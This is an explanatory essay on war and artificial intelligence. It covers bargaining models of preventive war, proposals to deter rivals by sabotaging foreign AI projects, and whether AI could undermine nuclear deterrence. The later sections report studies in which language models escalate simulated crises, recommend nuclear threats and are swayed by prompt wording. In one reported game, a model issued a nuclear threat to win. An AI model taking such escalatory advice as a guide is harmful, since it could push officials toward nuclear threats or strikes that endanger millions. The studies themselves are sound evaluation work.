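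A weak state can bargain too. If its rival would win 80% of the time and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the rival expects 0.7 from war and the weak state expects 0.1, so both would prefer an 80–20 split. An explanation of a war between rational leaders therefore has to show what prevented a bargain, as well as that one side expected to gain from fighting.

Fearon argues that one of the two main obstacles to a peaceful settlement is that leaders know things about their own forces that other governments don't, and have reasons to bluff. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, many Russians underestimated Japan's army. Japanese leaders could not correct them just by saying the army was stronger, because the Russians had no reason to believe them, and revealing Japan's war plans would have made winning harder.

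The other obstacle is the commitment problem, which can cause a war even when both sides know everything about each other.

### Why a rising power may be unable to buy peace

Suppose the prize is worth 1 every year, and each state values next year's prize at 0.9 of this year's. The prize is then worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 in total. A war gives the winner the prize for good but does damage worth 0.1 a year to each side, or 1 in total after the same discounting.

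One of the states is rising. Its chance of winning a war is 50% this year but will be 80% from next year onwards. If its rival fights now, the rival expects

war now: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.0

If the rival waits, a war next year would be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1.0 to it. The rising state will then have no reason to leave it any more than that. The best the rising state can do is hand over the entire prize this year, which gives the rival

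peace: 1 + 0.9 × 1.0 = 1.9

If AI were about to make one state much stronger, a rival might attack before that happened. Both states would be better off if the rising state could promise the rival a generous share of what they are competing over in later years, but nobody could make it keep that promise once it was stronger.

If the rising state's odds of winning increase only to 55%, a war next year is worth 0.45 × 10 − 1 = 3.5 to the rival, and peace is worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15. That is more than the 4.0 the rival would expect from war now, so the two can strike a deal. A deal is possible as long as the rising state's odds don't exceed about 57%.

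These figures assume that the rising state later takes everything it can. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) instead considers the most that the rising state could credibly promise its rival. At 80% odds of winning, it could get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it would never settle for less than 7 out of 10. That leaves at most 3 for its rival, which makes peace worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7 to the rival, so the rival still attacks. No deal is possible once the rising state's odds exceed about 77%. Between 57% and 77%, peace depends on how much the stronger state chooses to leave its rival.

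Powell's general rule is that bargaining fails when the shift in power in one period is larger than what war would waste. In the 80% case, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3 and war would waste 2, so bargaining fails.

Fearon concludes from the model that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, not necessarily because it fears an invasion. A government could therefore be tempted to attack a foreign AI project even if it was sure that its rival would never invade, because it expected to lose every future dispute over trade, territory and technology.

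The losses from war matter as much as the odds of winning. In this example, each side would have to lose at least 0.4 a year from war, four times the amount assumed, before the rival would accept a jump to 80%.

History does not always fit this theory. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, but it did not attack the Soviet Union to keep its monopoly, and the Soviet Union did not attack to prevent that monopoly. In *Fighting rather than Bargaining*, Fearon also acknowledges that long conflicts often end in negotiated settlements, which is odd if the sides were fighting because neither could trust the other to keep a deal.

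### Whether AI would shift power enough, and fast enough

The same model can show how the speed and duration of a shift change the result. This table gives the payoffs, based on the numbers above, for whichever state has the most reason to attack.

| Rising state's odds, starting from 50% | Payoff from war | Best payoff from peace | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump to 80% for good | 4.0 | 1.9 | Rival attacks |
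| Climb to 80% by six points a year | 4.0 | 4.06 | Peace |
| Jump to 70% for good | 4.0 | 2.8 | Rival attacks |
| Jump to 70% for one year, then fall back to 50% | 4.0 | 4.24 | Peace |

A 30-point shift in the balance of power that causes a war when it happens in one year can happen peacefully when it is spread over five years. It therefore matters a great deal whether AI would shift the balance suddenly.

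Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a sudden shift in power might lead to war. They expect that a country that fully automates its AI research could expand that research so quickly that a lead of a few months would become a very large one. The leading country could then invent new weapons faster than anyone could copy them. In their view, even nuclear deterrence might fail.

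In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr expects AI to shift power in many small steps, because some fields will advance much sooner than others and a discovery must be tested and put into production before it makes a country stronger. James Fearon makes a similar point about armies in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Carrying out even a brilliant plan for a drone swarm requires factories, trained crews and thousands of decisions by people who disagree with one another.

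These delays seem more reliable for physical weapons than for software. A cyberattack needs no factory, and an AI system that finds a way into a rival's networks could use it the same day. Fearon accepts that an AI able to disable an opponent's military communications while protecting its own side's could greatly help conventional forces for a while, though he doesn't know whether this is realistic.

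The shift would also have to affect something worth fighting over. Azerbaijan took Nagorno-Karabakh partly because it was early to use drones well, and an AI advantage might likewise help a state seize limited territory. China might use better targeting to disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan. But Fearon guesses that AI would help defenders more once both sides had it, because better sensors make attacking troops easier to hit as they cross open ground.

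#### What rivals would know

A rival has reason to attack in advance only if it expects a shift in power, and it may start a war even if that expectation is wrong. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that what leaders believe about AI will matter more than what it can do.

Two of his fellow contributors disagree about whether speed makes the AI race more dangerous. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period before AGI when governments have to guess what their rivals can do, and she suggests that a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger because it pushes companies and countries to cut corners. The bargaining model gives some support to both views. Openness makes bluffing and false alarms less likely, but the weaker side has the most reason to fight when a shift is fast and everyone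 can see it.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that such a war is unlikely in absolute terms. In another version of the study, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, they write that the odds are highest if leaders believe AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Leaders also have to think that an attack would succeed with acceptable consequences and that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

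Urging governments to take advanced AI seriously could also raise the risk of war. The belief that AI could suddenly shift the balance of power might persuade one leader to support a treaty and another to bomb a data centre. By Mazarr's account, most reports on Chinese officials' views describe a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model, and nobody in Beijing seems to see a moment of defeat approaching. That is reassuring, but one impressive breakthrough could change those views.

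#### Whether the lead would last

Other countries might copy or steal the breakthrough. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let American companies reach AGI first, then spy on them and put the technology to better use. Attacking those companies would only hinder that strategy.

As the table shows, a rival can accept a jump to 70% if it expects to catch up in a year. But a larger temporary lead can make the leader want to attack. Suppose the leader's chance of winning a war rises to 80% this year and will return to 50% next year. If it fights now, its expected payoff is 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7. If it waits, its best payoff is 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4, because it can take the whole prize this year but must then go back to bargaining as an equal.

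Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The United States did not attack the Soviet Union to preserve its nuclear monopoly between 1945 and 1949, which is a reason to doubt this, although a war to stop Soviet scientists would have been a far larger undertaking than a cyberattack on a laboratory.

### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

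Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, proposed in 2025 with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states could use the temptation to attack as a deterrent. Each state would threaten to sabotage any foreign project that seemed about to give its owner permanent dominance. States that expected sabotage would have little reason to start such a project. The three called this idea mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

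A government would begin by spying on foreign laboratories and telling its rivals which activities it would not tolerate. If a rival went ahead, the government might secretly sabotage a training run. After that it could attack the project's computers openly, then strike the data centres or their power supply, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. The early steps are meant to give the other side a chance to back down.

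The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stalemate in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. But nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation, whereas a government using MAIM would disable a project before anybody finished it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this means it doesn't matter whether the victim can work out who sabotaged it. A developer that expects sabotage from someone still has a reason to hold back.

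#### Seeing the project

Foreign spies would find it even harder than treaty inspectors to tell what the chips in a data centre were doing, an objection Jason Ross Arnold raised in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*. Developers can also make a model considerably more capable after training, so even an accurate report on it could soon be outdated.

Supporters hope the threat of sabotage would persuade rivals to accept inspections. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues work, calls this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), because a government needs a believable threat to get inspections but needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The government could avoid this problem by threatening something other than the AI project, but that would be blackmail on a scale MIRI considers unprecedented.

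#### Drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja would draw a red line at a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation without human involvement. MIRI objects that research can approach this line gradually, with no single step that clearly justifies an attack. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, also thinks MAIM lacks features that make nuclear deterrence work. No government treated the speed-up in AI research that Amodei described in September as crossing a red line, and it is hard to say where between that speed-up and full automation governments should draw one.

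A rival might also notice too late if automated research could produce a superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections expect the process to take months to years. They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested that threshold.

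The comparison is only partly convincing. Everyone would know about a blackout across the United States, but a government could cross a vague line in AI research without knowing it, and its rival could wrongly think it had.

#### Stopping the project

Sabotage might only slow a project down. If someone corrupts a training run, the developer can go back to the last saved copy. The Stuxnet worm, which damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have. In two tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress.

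Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM might not stop a determined state, but they argue that it would still make dangerous methods more expensive and reveal how far that state was willing to go.

In the bargaining example, delay could help a good deal, but only if it makes the shift in power more gradual. The rival can tolerate a rise of six points a year but not a sudden jump of thirty. If sabotage postpones the jump by a year without making it more gradual, the rival will be in the same position a year later.

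#### Keeping the conflict small

Mazarr, of the American research organisation RAND, thinks MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence was fairly stable because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM would make striking first the normal policy. He and two colleagues warned of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr also doubts that either the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

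Hendrycks and Khoja answer that an AI race would create these dangers anyway, and that if governments are going to consider sabotage, it would be better for them to discuss the rules beforehand. Their argument has merit, because spies and military hackers already watch foreign technology companies. But an official doctrine of sabotage could make an attack seem more normal and therefore more likely.

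The two camps give opposite advice about defending AI projects. Under MAIM, states should avoid protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see it as an escalation. Mazarr wants states to hide, disperse and harden their projects, and wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI industries. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also favour resilience, however AI develops.

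*Against racing to AGI* warns that if AI projects became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missiles would be the only threat left, and each decision to enforce a red line would be a decision about open war. Leaving projects easy to hack is also risky. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Mueller points out that some attacks on AI would be so cheap that a government might try them even with little hope of success, and that the threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay anonymous.

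Hardening AI projects looks like the better choice if power will shift gradually, because a government can then tolerate its rival's project. It looks worse if one project could suddenly shift the balance of power, because outsiders can't see into a well-protected project.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear weapons make the losses from war far greater than the value of almost any prize. In the bargaining example, a rival would accept even a jump to 80% if the losses from war were four times as large, and nuclear retaliation would inflict much more than that on both sides. This explains why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, even though the United States, China and South Korea all have vastly larger economies. It also means a country made rich by AI could not easily use its wealth to control a nuclear-armed opponent.

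The most dangerous thing AI could do to the balance of power would therefore be to make a nuclear war seem cheap to one side. An attacker would need to go through several steps:

1. AI combines sonar, satellite images and intercepted signals to find submarines, mobile launchers and bombers.
2. It keeps track of all of them until the attacker's weapons arrive.
3. Cyberattacks break the links between leaders and any surviving weapons, or disable the weapons themselves.
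4. Missile defences shoot down whatever the victim still manages to launch.

An attacker doesn't need any one step to be perfect if later steps stop the warheads it misses. If a country has 100 warheads, a surprise attack might destroy 90, cyberattacks might disable five of the remaining ten, and missile defences might intercept four of the last five, so that one gets through. If each step goes somewhat worse, with 80% destroyed, 30% of the rest disabled and 60% of those launched shot down, five or six get through. These numbers are made up, but they illustrate how much an attacker would be gambling on systems that nobody can test together beforehand.

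#### What stands in the way

Radar and most light don't travel far through seawater, so navies search for submarines largely by listening. Better software can pick a faint sound out of the noise, but only if the sound reaches a microphone. On land, missile launchers can be moved by truck. A missile fired at one from another continent may take half an hour to arrive, and by then a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where a satellite saw it. An attacker could watch the truck continuously and redirect the missile in flight, but would have to do this for every launcher at once.

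In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon complains that debates about superintelligence allow it any power short of breaking the laws of physics, and he tries to set some limits. He argues that an AI can't predict which route a general will take if the general chooses it by a private coin toss. It also couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success in an attack that depends on thousands of uncertain steps and that nobody can rehearse. He draws on Edward Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining all the sensor data may be impossible for any computer, and that defenders can use decoys to make the problem as hard as they like.

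The defender has many other options:

- It can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks more thoroughly, and use printed code tables for messages that have to travel by radio.
- If the oceans became transparent, Russia could put missile submarines in Lake Baikal, and the United States could put them in Lake Superior.
- Against better missile defences, it could use missiles that change course unpredictably or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's country in advance.

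Cyberattacks might even discourage war slightly, because a general who can't tell whether hackers have got into his systems has less confidence in any complicated plan, including a first strike.

Fearon makes a strong case that no sensible leader could be confident of disarming a well-prepared nuclear power. His case is weaker when the defender has only a few weapons and little money for decoys. It also depends on the defender having time to respond, and he concedes that AI might make a first strike against current forces more likely to succeed.

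#### What a frightened government might do

The countermeasures can themselves be dangerous. A government that fears for its weapons has three obvious ways to protect them, and governments have used versions of all three.

A state can make its weapons harder to destroy by spreading them among more trucks, boats and hiding places, but this also leaves more people in charge of them, in more places where something can go wrong. Bombs hidden in a foreign city would be the extreme case.

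A government that fears losing its missiles in an attack might plan to launch them as soon as its sensors report incoming weapons, since a missile that has left its silo is safe from attack. If the report is false, the government will have started the war. It could also load targets into the missiles beforehand so that they don't rely on later communication, which protects against hackers but leaves no way to call the missiles back. AI advice during a crisis could further shorten the time for a decision.

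The government can also build more weapons. Russian worries about American missile defences, and about the American withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, seem to have contributed to the development of Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo designed to avoid those defences. Fear of future defences seems to have been enough to prompt this work, without any breakthrough in AI.

If both sides think that striking first is a great advantage, a peaceful bargain may become impossible to keep. In the earlier example, the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by going to war. If either state would win 65% of the time by striking first, each expects 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 from a surprise attack. A deal would have to give both of them at least 0.55 to remove the temptation, which adds up to more than the whole prize. According to Fearon's 1995 article, no deal is safe when attacking first, rather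 than being attacked, raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from war, measured as a share of the prize. Here the chance rises by 30 points, from 35% to 65%, while the combined losses are 20% of the prize.

Powell shows that an advantage to striking first creates another form of the commitment problem. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts some power to that opponent.

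Fearon finds no evidence that European leaders in July 1914 thought war was certain regardless of what diplomats agreed, even though they held extreme views about the advantages of attacking. He thinks first-strike advantages usually make other disputes harder to settle. Nuclear war would be so destructive that the expected benefits of striking first would outweigh the harm only if AI made an almost perfect attack likely. In an intense crisis, though, a leader who thinks the other side believes it can carry out such an attack might strike first.

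### Arms races, forecasts and the end of New START

Political scientists disagree about whether arms races cause wars. Michael Wallace found in 1979 that serious disputes between great powers were far more likely to end in war if an arms race had come first. Paul Diehl measured military build-ups differently in 1983 and found a much weaker connection. In both studies, the arms races may have been a symptom of the hostility that caused the wars, because governments buy weapons when they already expect to fight.

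Theorists also disagree. Fearon argues that an arms race does not explain a war unless something also prevents a bargain. Powell describes one way the expense of arming could prevent one. In the yearly example, two equal states that share the prize get 0.5 a year each. If each also has to spend 0.15 a year on weapons to deter the other, peace is worth only 0.35 × 10 = 3.5. War is worth 4.0 if the winner can stop paying for the weapons. An AI arms race could become expensive enough to matter in this way, but if nuclear weapons were involved, the war would also do more damage.

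Forecasts of nuclear war don't show how much AI adds to the risk. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045, while the median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, gave 1%. These estimates cover all causes and would be alarming even if AI added nothing. A forecaster could change them because of Ukraine, Taiwan or Kashmir without considering AI. Burdette and Demelash consider AI specifically, but their phrase "low in absolute terms" could mean many different numbers.

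New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. AI had very little to do with its end. The treaty allowed only one extension, which the two governments used in 2021. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine.

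Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the Trump administration promised a new era of arms control after the treaty expired but had not engaged constructively with China or Russia by September. All three countries are modernising their arsenals to close what they see as gaps in deterrence.

AI could make a replacement nuclear arms treaty harder to negotiate. Suppose a government wants 20 warheads to survive a surprise attack and expects a fifth of its force to survive. It needs 100 warheads. If it comes to believe that AI-assisted tracking would cut the survivors to a tenth, it needs 200, and a treaty that limits it to 100 would leave it with only 10 survivors. Its rival may respond to the extra warheads by asking for more of its own. Decoys and better hiding places would restore the number of survivors without adding warheads, but they would make it harder for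 inspectors to count the real ones.

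## Machine speed and machine advice in military crises

A government that plans to launch its nuclear missiles on warning of an attack leaves its leaders only minutes to decide whether the warning is real. AI could help them by checking the warning faster, but it could also give them bad information or advice. Military planners might also conclude from AI's speed that leaders need even less time.

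### From sensor to leader

A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive. In that time, sensors must detect it, analysts must interpret the signal, advisers must prepare options, and a leader must choose one. AI could be used at each of these stages.

| Stage | How AI could help | How AI could do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Pick out a launch sooner | Mistake something harmless for an attack |
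| Analysts | Combine thousands of reports in minutes | Present a guess, or a faked video, as a finding |
| Advisers | Compare more options | Leave out a peaceful option, or rank a forceful one first |
| Leader | Leave more time to think | Create an expectation of an instant answer |

Suppose detecting a launch and sending orders take 10 of the 30 minutes, and analysis and preparing options take another 12. The leader has 8 minutes left to think. If AI cuts the 12 minutes to 4, the leader could have 16. But planners who fear losing their missiles could instead schedule the launch 8 minutes earlier, and the leader would still have only 8 minutes.

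Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form that people will control any decision to use nuclear weapons, as Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) note in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. Presidents Biden and Xi made one such promise in a joint statement in 2024. These promises cover only the last row of the table. A president could keep full control of the decision and still depend on software for nearly everything they know about an attack.

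### The false alarm of 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Relations were very bad, since a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he couldn't be sure. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he knew the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds had set off the alarm.

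Delay was useful here because it gave radar time to confirm or contradict the satellite warning. Radar would have picked up real missiles some minutes after the satellites did. If software had combined the satellite data into a single high-confidence alert and sent it straight to the Kremlin, nobody with Petrov's doubts would have seen it first.

The Petrov case is still weaker evidence for human judgement than it seems. Petrov had no power to launch anything, and his superiors might well have waited for radar confirmation too. Much of the story comes from his own later account. Better software might also have recognised the sunlight and prevented the alarm.

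People can also mistakenly reject correct information from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Better warning systems may make it harder to do what Petrov did. Suppose the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 each year and the system would always detect one. If it also gives a false alarm once every ten years on average, an alarm has about a 1% chance of being real. Software that reduced false alarms to one a century would raise this to about 9%. An alarm would still probably be false, but the officer on duty would probably never have seen a false one. Research that Kahn and colleagues review suggests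 the officer might trust the alarm too much, because people made more errors of over-reliance when an automated aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

### When machines react to machines

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell to nearly 1,000 points, or about 9%, below the previous day's close. US regulators traced much of the fall to one investor's automated program for selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and resold them, often to one another. This increased the volume, so the first program sold faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged about 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. The exchange's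 automatic safeguard then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

Two militaries could get into a similar loop if each let software respond to the other's drones or cyberattacks. If each response is 10% stronger than the one before, the 20th is nearly seven times as strong as the first attack. Officials who take a day to approve each response would have almost three weeks to notice the pattern and call the other side, but they would have only 20 seconds if the systems responded every second on their own.

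The flash crash exaggerates the danger for most military operations, which need ships, aircraft or troops that can't act thousands of times a second. The comparison fits cyber operations much better than nuclear weapons. But a single exchange ran the futures market and could halt all trading there at once, and stock exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades. In a war, nobody has the authority to pause both sides, and deaths can't be undone. The cause of the crash is also disputed. American prosecutors later charged a trader in London whose fake orders, they said, had contributed to it.

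### What militaries already use

Militaries mainly use AI in these decisions through decision-support systems, which gather information or recommend actions but leave the formal decision to a person. Kahn and colleagues say most are still in development, but several are in use. Ukraine's Delta combines data from battlefield sensors, and Israel used Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Kahn and colleagues think early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to review each target were probably wrong, and that its use reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders were willing to accept.

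The American equivalent is the Maven Smart System, which uses image recognition and other data to find targets. With Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. In the war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received in minutes information that used to take hours or days, which helped them strike thousands of targets quickly. Twenty people can't question each target as closely as 2,000 could, unless the software also does much of the checking.

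The US military also uses general-purpose language models. According to Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, it used Anthropic's Claude during the January 2026 raid to capture the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, and xAI agreed to let it use Grok in classified systems. The Pentagon is also setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its drone programmes.

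These examples mostly concern conventional targets, and none shows a language model with any control over nuclear weapons. The link to nuclear war is less direct. A side that can find and strike thousands of targets in days may make a nuclear-armed opponent fear that its own missiles are next, and the opponent's leaders would then have to decide quickly too.

### Whether people defer to automated advice

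Keeping a person in charge helps only if that person is willing to reject bad advice. Automation bias is excessive reliance on a machine, and algorithm aversion is unjustified distrust of one. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest test of both in a security setting, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, they received a recommendation that was randomly right or wrong and supposedly came from an AI system or a human analyst. They could then change their answer.

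People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. This fits the idea that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in a technology. Participants also changed their answers more often in the harder rounds, by about three percentage points. This effect is small but concerning for crises.

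Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the first survey. The cadets changed their answers 6.5% of the time, against 11.6% for the public. (The paper's summary tables give 14% and 23%, which is a similar ratio.) Cadets also cared more than the public did about how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5% of the time for a well-tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in training, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a machine.

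Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that military education can help people use AI sensibly. But part of the gap has a simpler explanation. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and the public only 52%, barely better than guessing, so the public had more reason to take advice. The cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

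Both experiments measured how people identify aircraft in a survey, where mistakes have no consequences. A general deciding whether to recommend a strike has more experience and more to lose, and can ask questions. But the general may be unable to check the answer, whereas survey participants in the easier rounds could compare each aircraft with a guide.

### Language models in war games

In early tests described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), copies of one language model ran eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions, which the researchers scored from −2 for peaceful steps to 60 for a nuclear attack. None of the five models tested significantly reduced tensions over the two weeks, even when the game began without a conflict. GPT-3.5's average score rose from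 about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, but a version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared the decisions of 214 national security experts, working in 48 teams, with those of teams simulated by three OpenAI models. Both groups played the same game, about a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but two of them were also more willing to use a new AI weapon for automated targeting.

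When a model simulated a team's discussion, the players agreed with a "farcical harmony". Describing them all in the prompt as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. This would be a serious fault in an adviser, because leaders rely on their staff to disagree, and a simulated debate could make a narrow set of options look well tested.

These models are now obsolete. In the best-known recent study, *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced what they intended to do, and then privately chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At nuclear levels, there was a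 5% to 15% chance that an accident would make a player's action more escalatory than the one they chose, and only that player would know it was an accident.

No player chose any of the eight concessions in any game. The mildest action any player took was to return forces to where they had been before the crisis. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely deterred the opponent, who de-escalated on the next turn only 25% of the time.

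The models' behaviour also changed when time was short. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back while they escalated, but it won six of its eight games with a deadline. It reached the level of limited nuclear use in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. The other models had often predicted that it would stay restrained because it had been restrained so far. In one game, Claude was close to victory with one turn left and treated GPT-5.2's caution as a sign of weakness. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won.

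Time pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the games with deadlines also had more desperate scenarios, such as an imminent first strike or a plan to overthrow the government. Still, a model that seems cautious in ordinary testing might give different advice when an official tells it that only ten minutes remain.

### What the 95% figure means

Axios reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of Payne's games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gives the same percentage for nuclear signalling, a much milder step. Both figures come from Payne. In 95% of games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear signalling, such as announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons. Separately, 95% of games reached the level of limited nuclear use or higher.

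The second figure may overstate how often players used a weapon. Two of the levels above limited use are threats to destroy cities, so a player that skipped straight to such a threat would be counted without firing anything. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents pushed it up from lower levels.

The rules also rewarded escalation. Each turn, the player who took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a player who conceded while the other stood firm lost territory. A large enough lead won the game. Nuclear attacks wore down both sides' forces, but the score did not count deaths. In one briefing, players read that whoever struck first would probably survive and dominate. A model that escalated under these rules may have been playing the game well.

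No people played Payne's game, so it can't show that the models were more willing to use nuclear weapons than human players would have been. Real leaders have avoided using them in every crisis since 1945, but their record isn't directly comparable because the models were trying to win territory points.

### The nuclear benchmark

Jensen and colleagues came closer to testing advice. They work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and at Scale AI, which has worked on military decision software. Two experts wrote 151 scenarios: 76 about how far to escalate in a crisis, and 25 each about arms control, stopping another country's nuclear programme, and whether to build nuclear weapons. The researchers asked eight models to recommend a course of action from a fixed list. They varied which real country was making the decision and asked every question five times with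 the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers.

The models recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2% of answers about escalation, but they far more often recommended threatening to use them. Across the eight models, the share of answers recommending either threats or use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Almost all answers about whether to build nuclear weapons advised against it.

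The models often gave different answers to the same question:

| Model | Escalation: same answer all five times | Escalation: both nuclear and non-nuclear answers | Arms control: same answer all five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 72% | 13% | 86% |
| ERNIE | 49% | 17% | 48% |
| Claude | 47% | 17% | 75% |
| GPT | 47% | 21% | 63% |
| Qwen | 37% | 27% | 63% |
| Llama | 36% | 20% | 49% |
| GLM | 31% | 34% | 77% |
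| DeepSeek | 25% | 42% | 57% |

Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked a particular question. If five officers each ask it once, there is a 67% chance that at least one gets that recommendation. An officer who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model recommends one. A more consistent model isn't necessarily safer. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers.

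Claude was cautious in crises and never recommended using nuclear weapons, but it declined to cooperate with arms control agreements more often than five of the other seven models. GLM declined in 72% of its answers and Gemini in 69%, while ERNIE and GPT cooperated in slightly more than half of theirs. If officials relied on advice from models like these, they could find it harder to reach the agreements that prevent crises.

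That conclusion depends heavily on the models having only two choices, to cooperate or not. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a small sample of questions, the models picked it in 14 of 24 arms control answers and each time proposed cooperation with conditions. A human negotiator who wanted inspections first would probably do the same. Every arms control question also included an official's opinion, and the researchers had no version without one, so they couldn't measure how much it influenced the answers.

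Recommendations also varied by the country being advised. Across all models, nuclear threats and use made up 31% of recommendations to North Korea and 10% of those to the United States. This difference may reflect the countries' different forces and doctrines rather than bias. It could still cause problems if the same pattern appeared when an American analyst asked a model to predict North Korea's next move. The benchmark did not test this.

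Jensen and colleagues have no expert answers to the same questions, so nobody can say whether 8% or 23% is too high. Experienced officials might recommend a nuclear threat in some of the scenarios.

### How much depends on the question

In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country whose rival had only conventional forces and no way to retaliate against a nuclear strike. Launching always guaranteed victory, and the prompt mentioned neither civilians nor ethics. Even in a version where the country was certain to win without a nuclear attack, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended launching in 40% of runs in English, but never in Japanese.

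Touchent also tested the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the question, by instructing the model to do all its analysis in a particular language. When the question was in English, the launch rate was 40% without this instruction. The seemingly harmless instruction to reason in English raised it to 93%, while with an instruction to reason in Japanese it was 37%.

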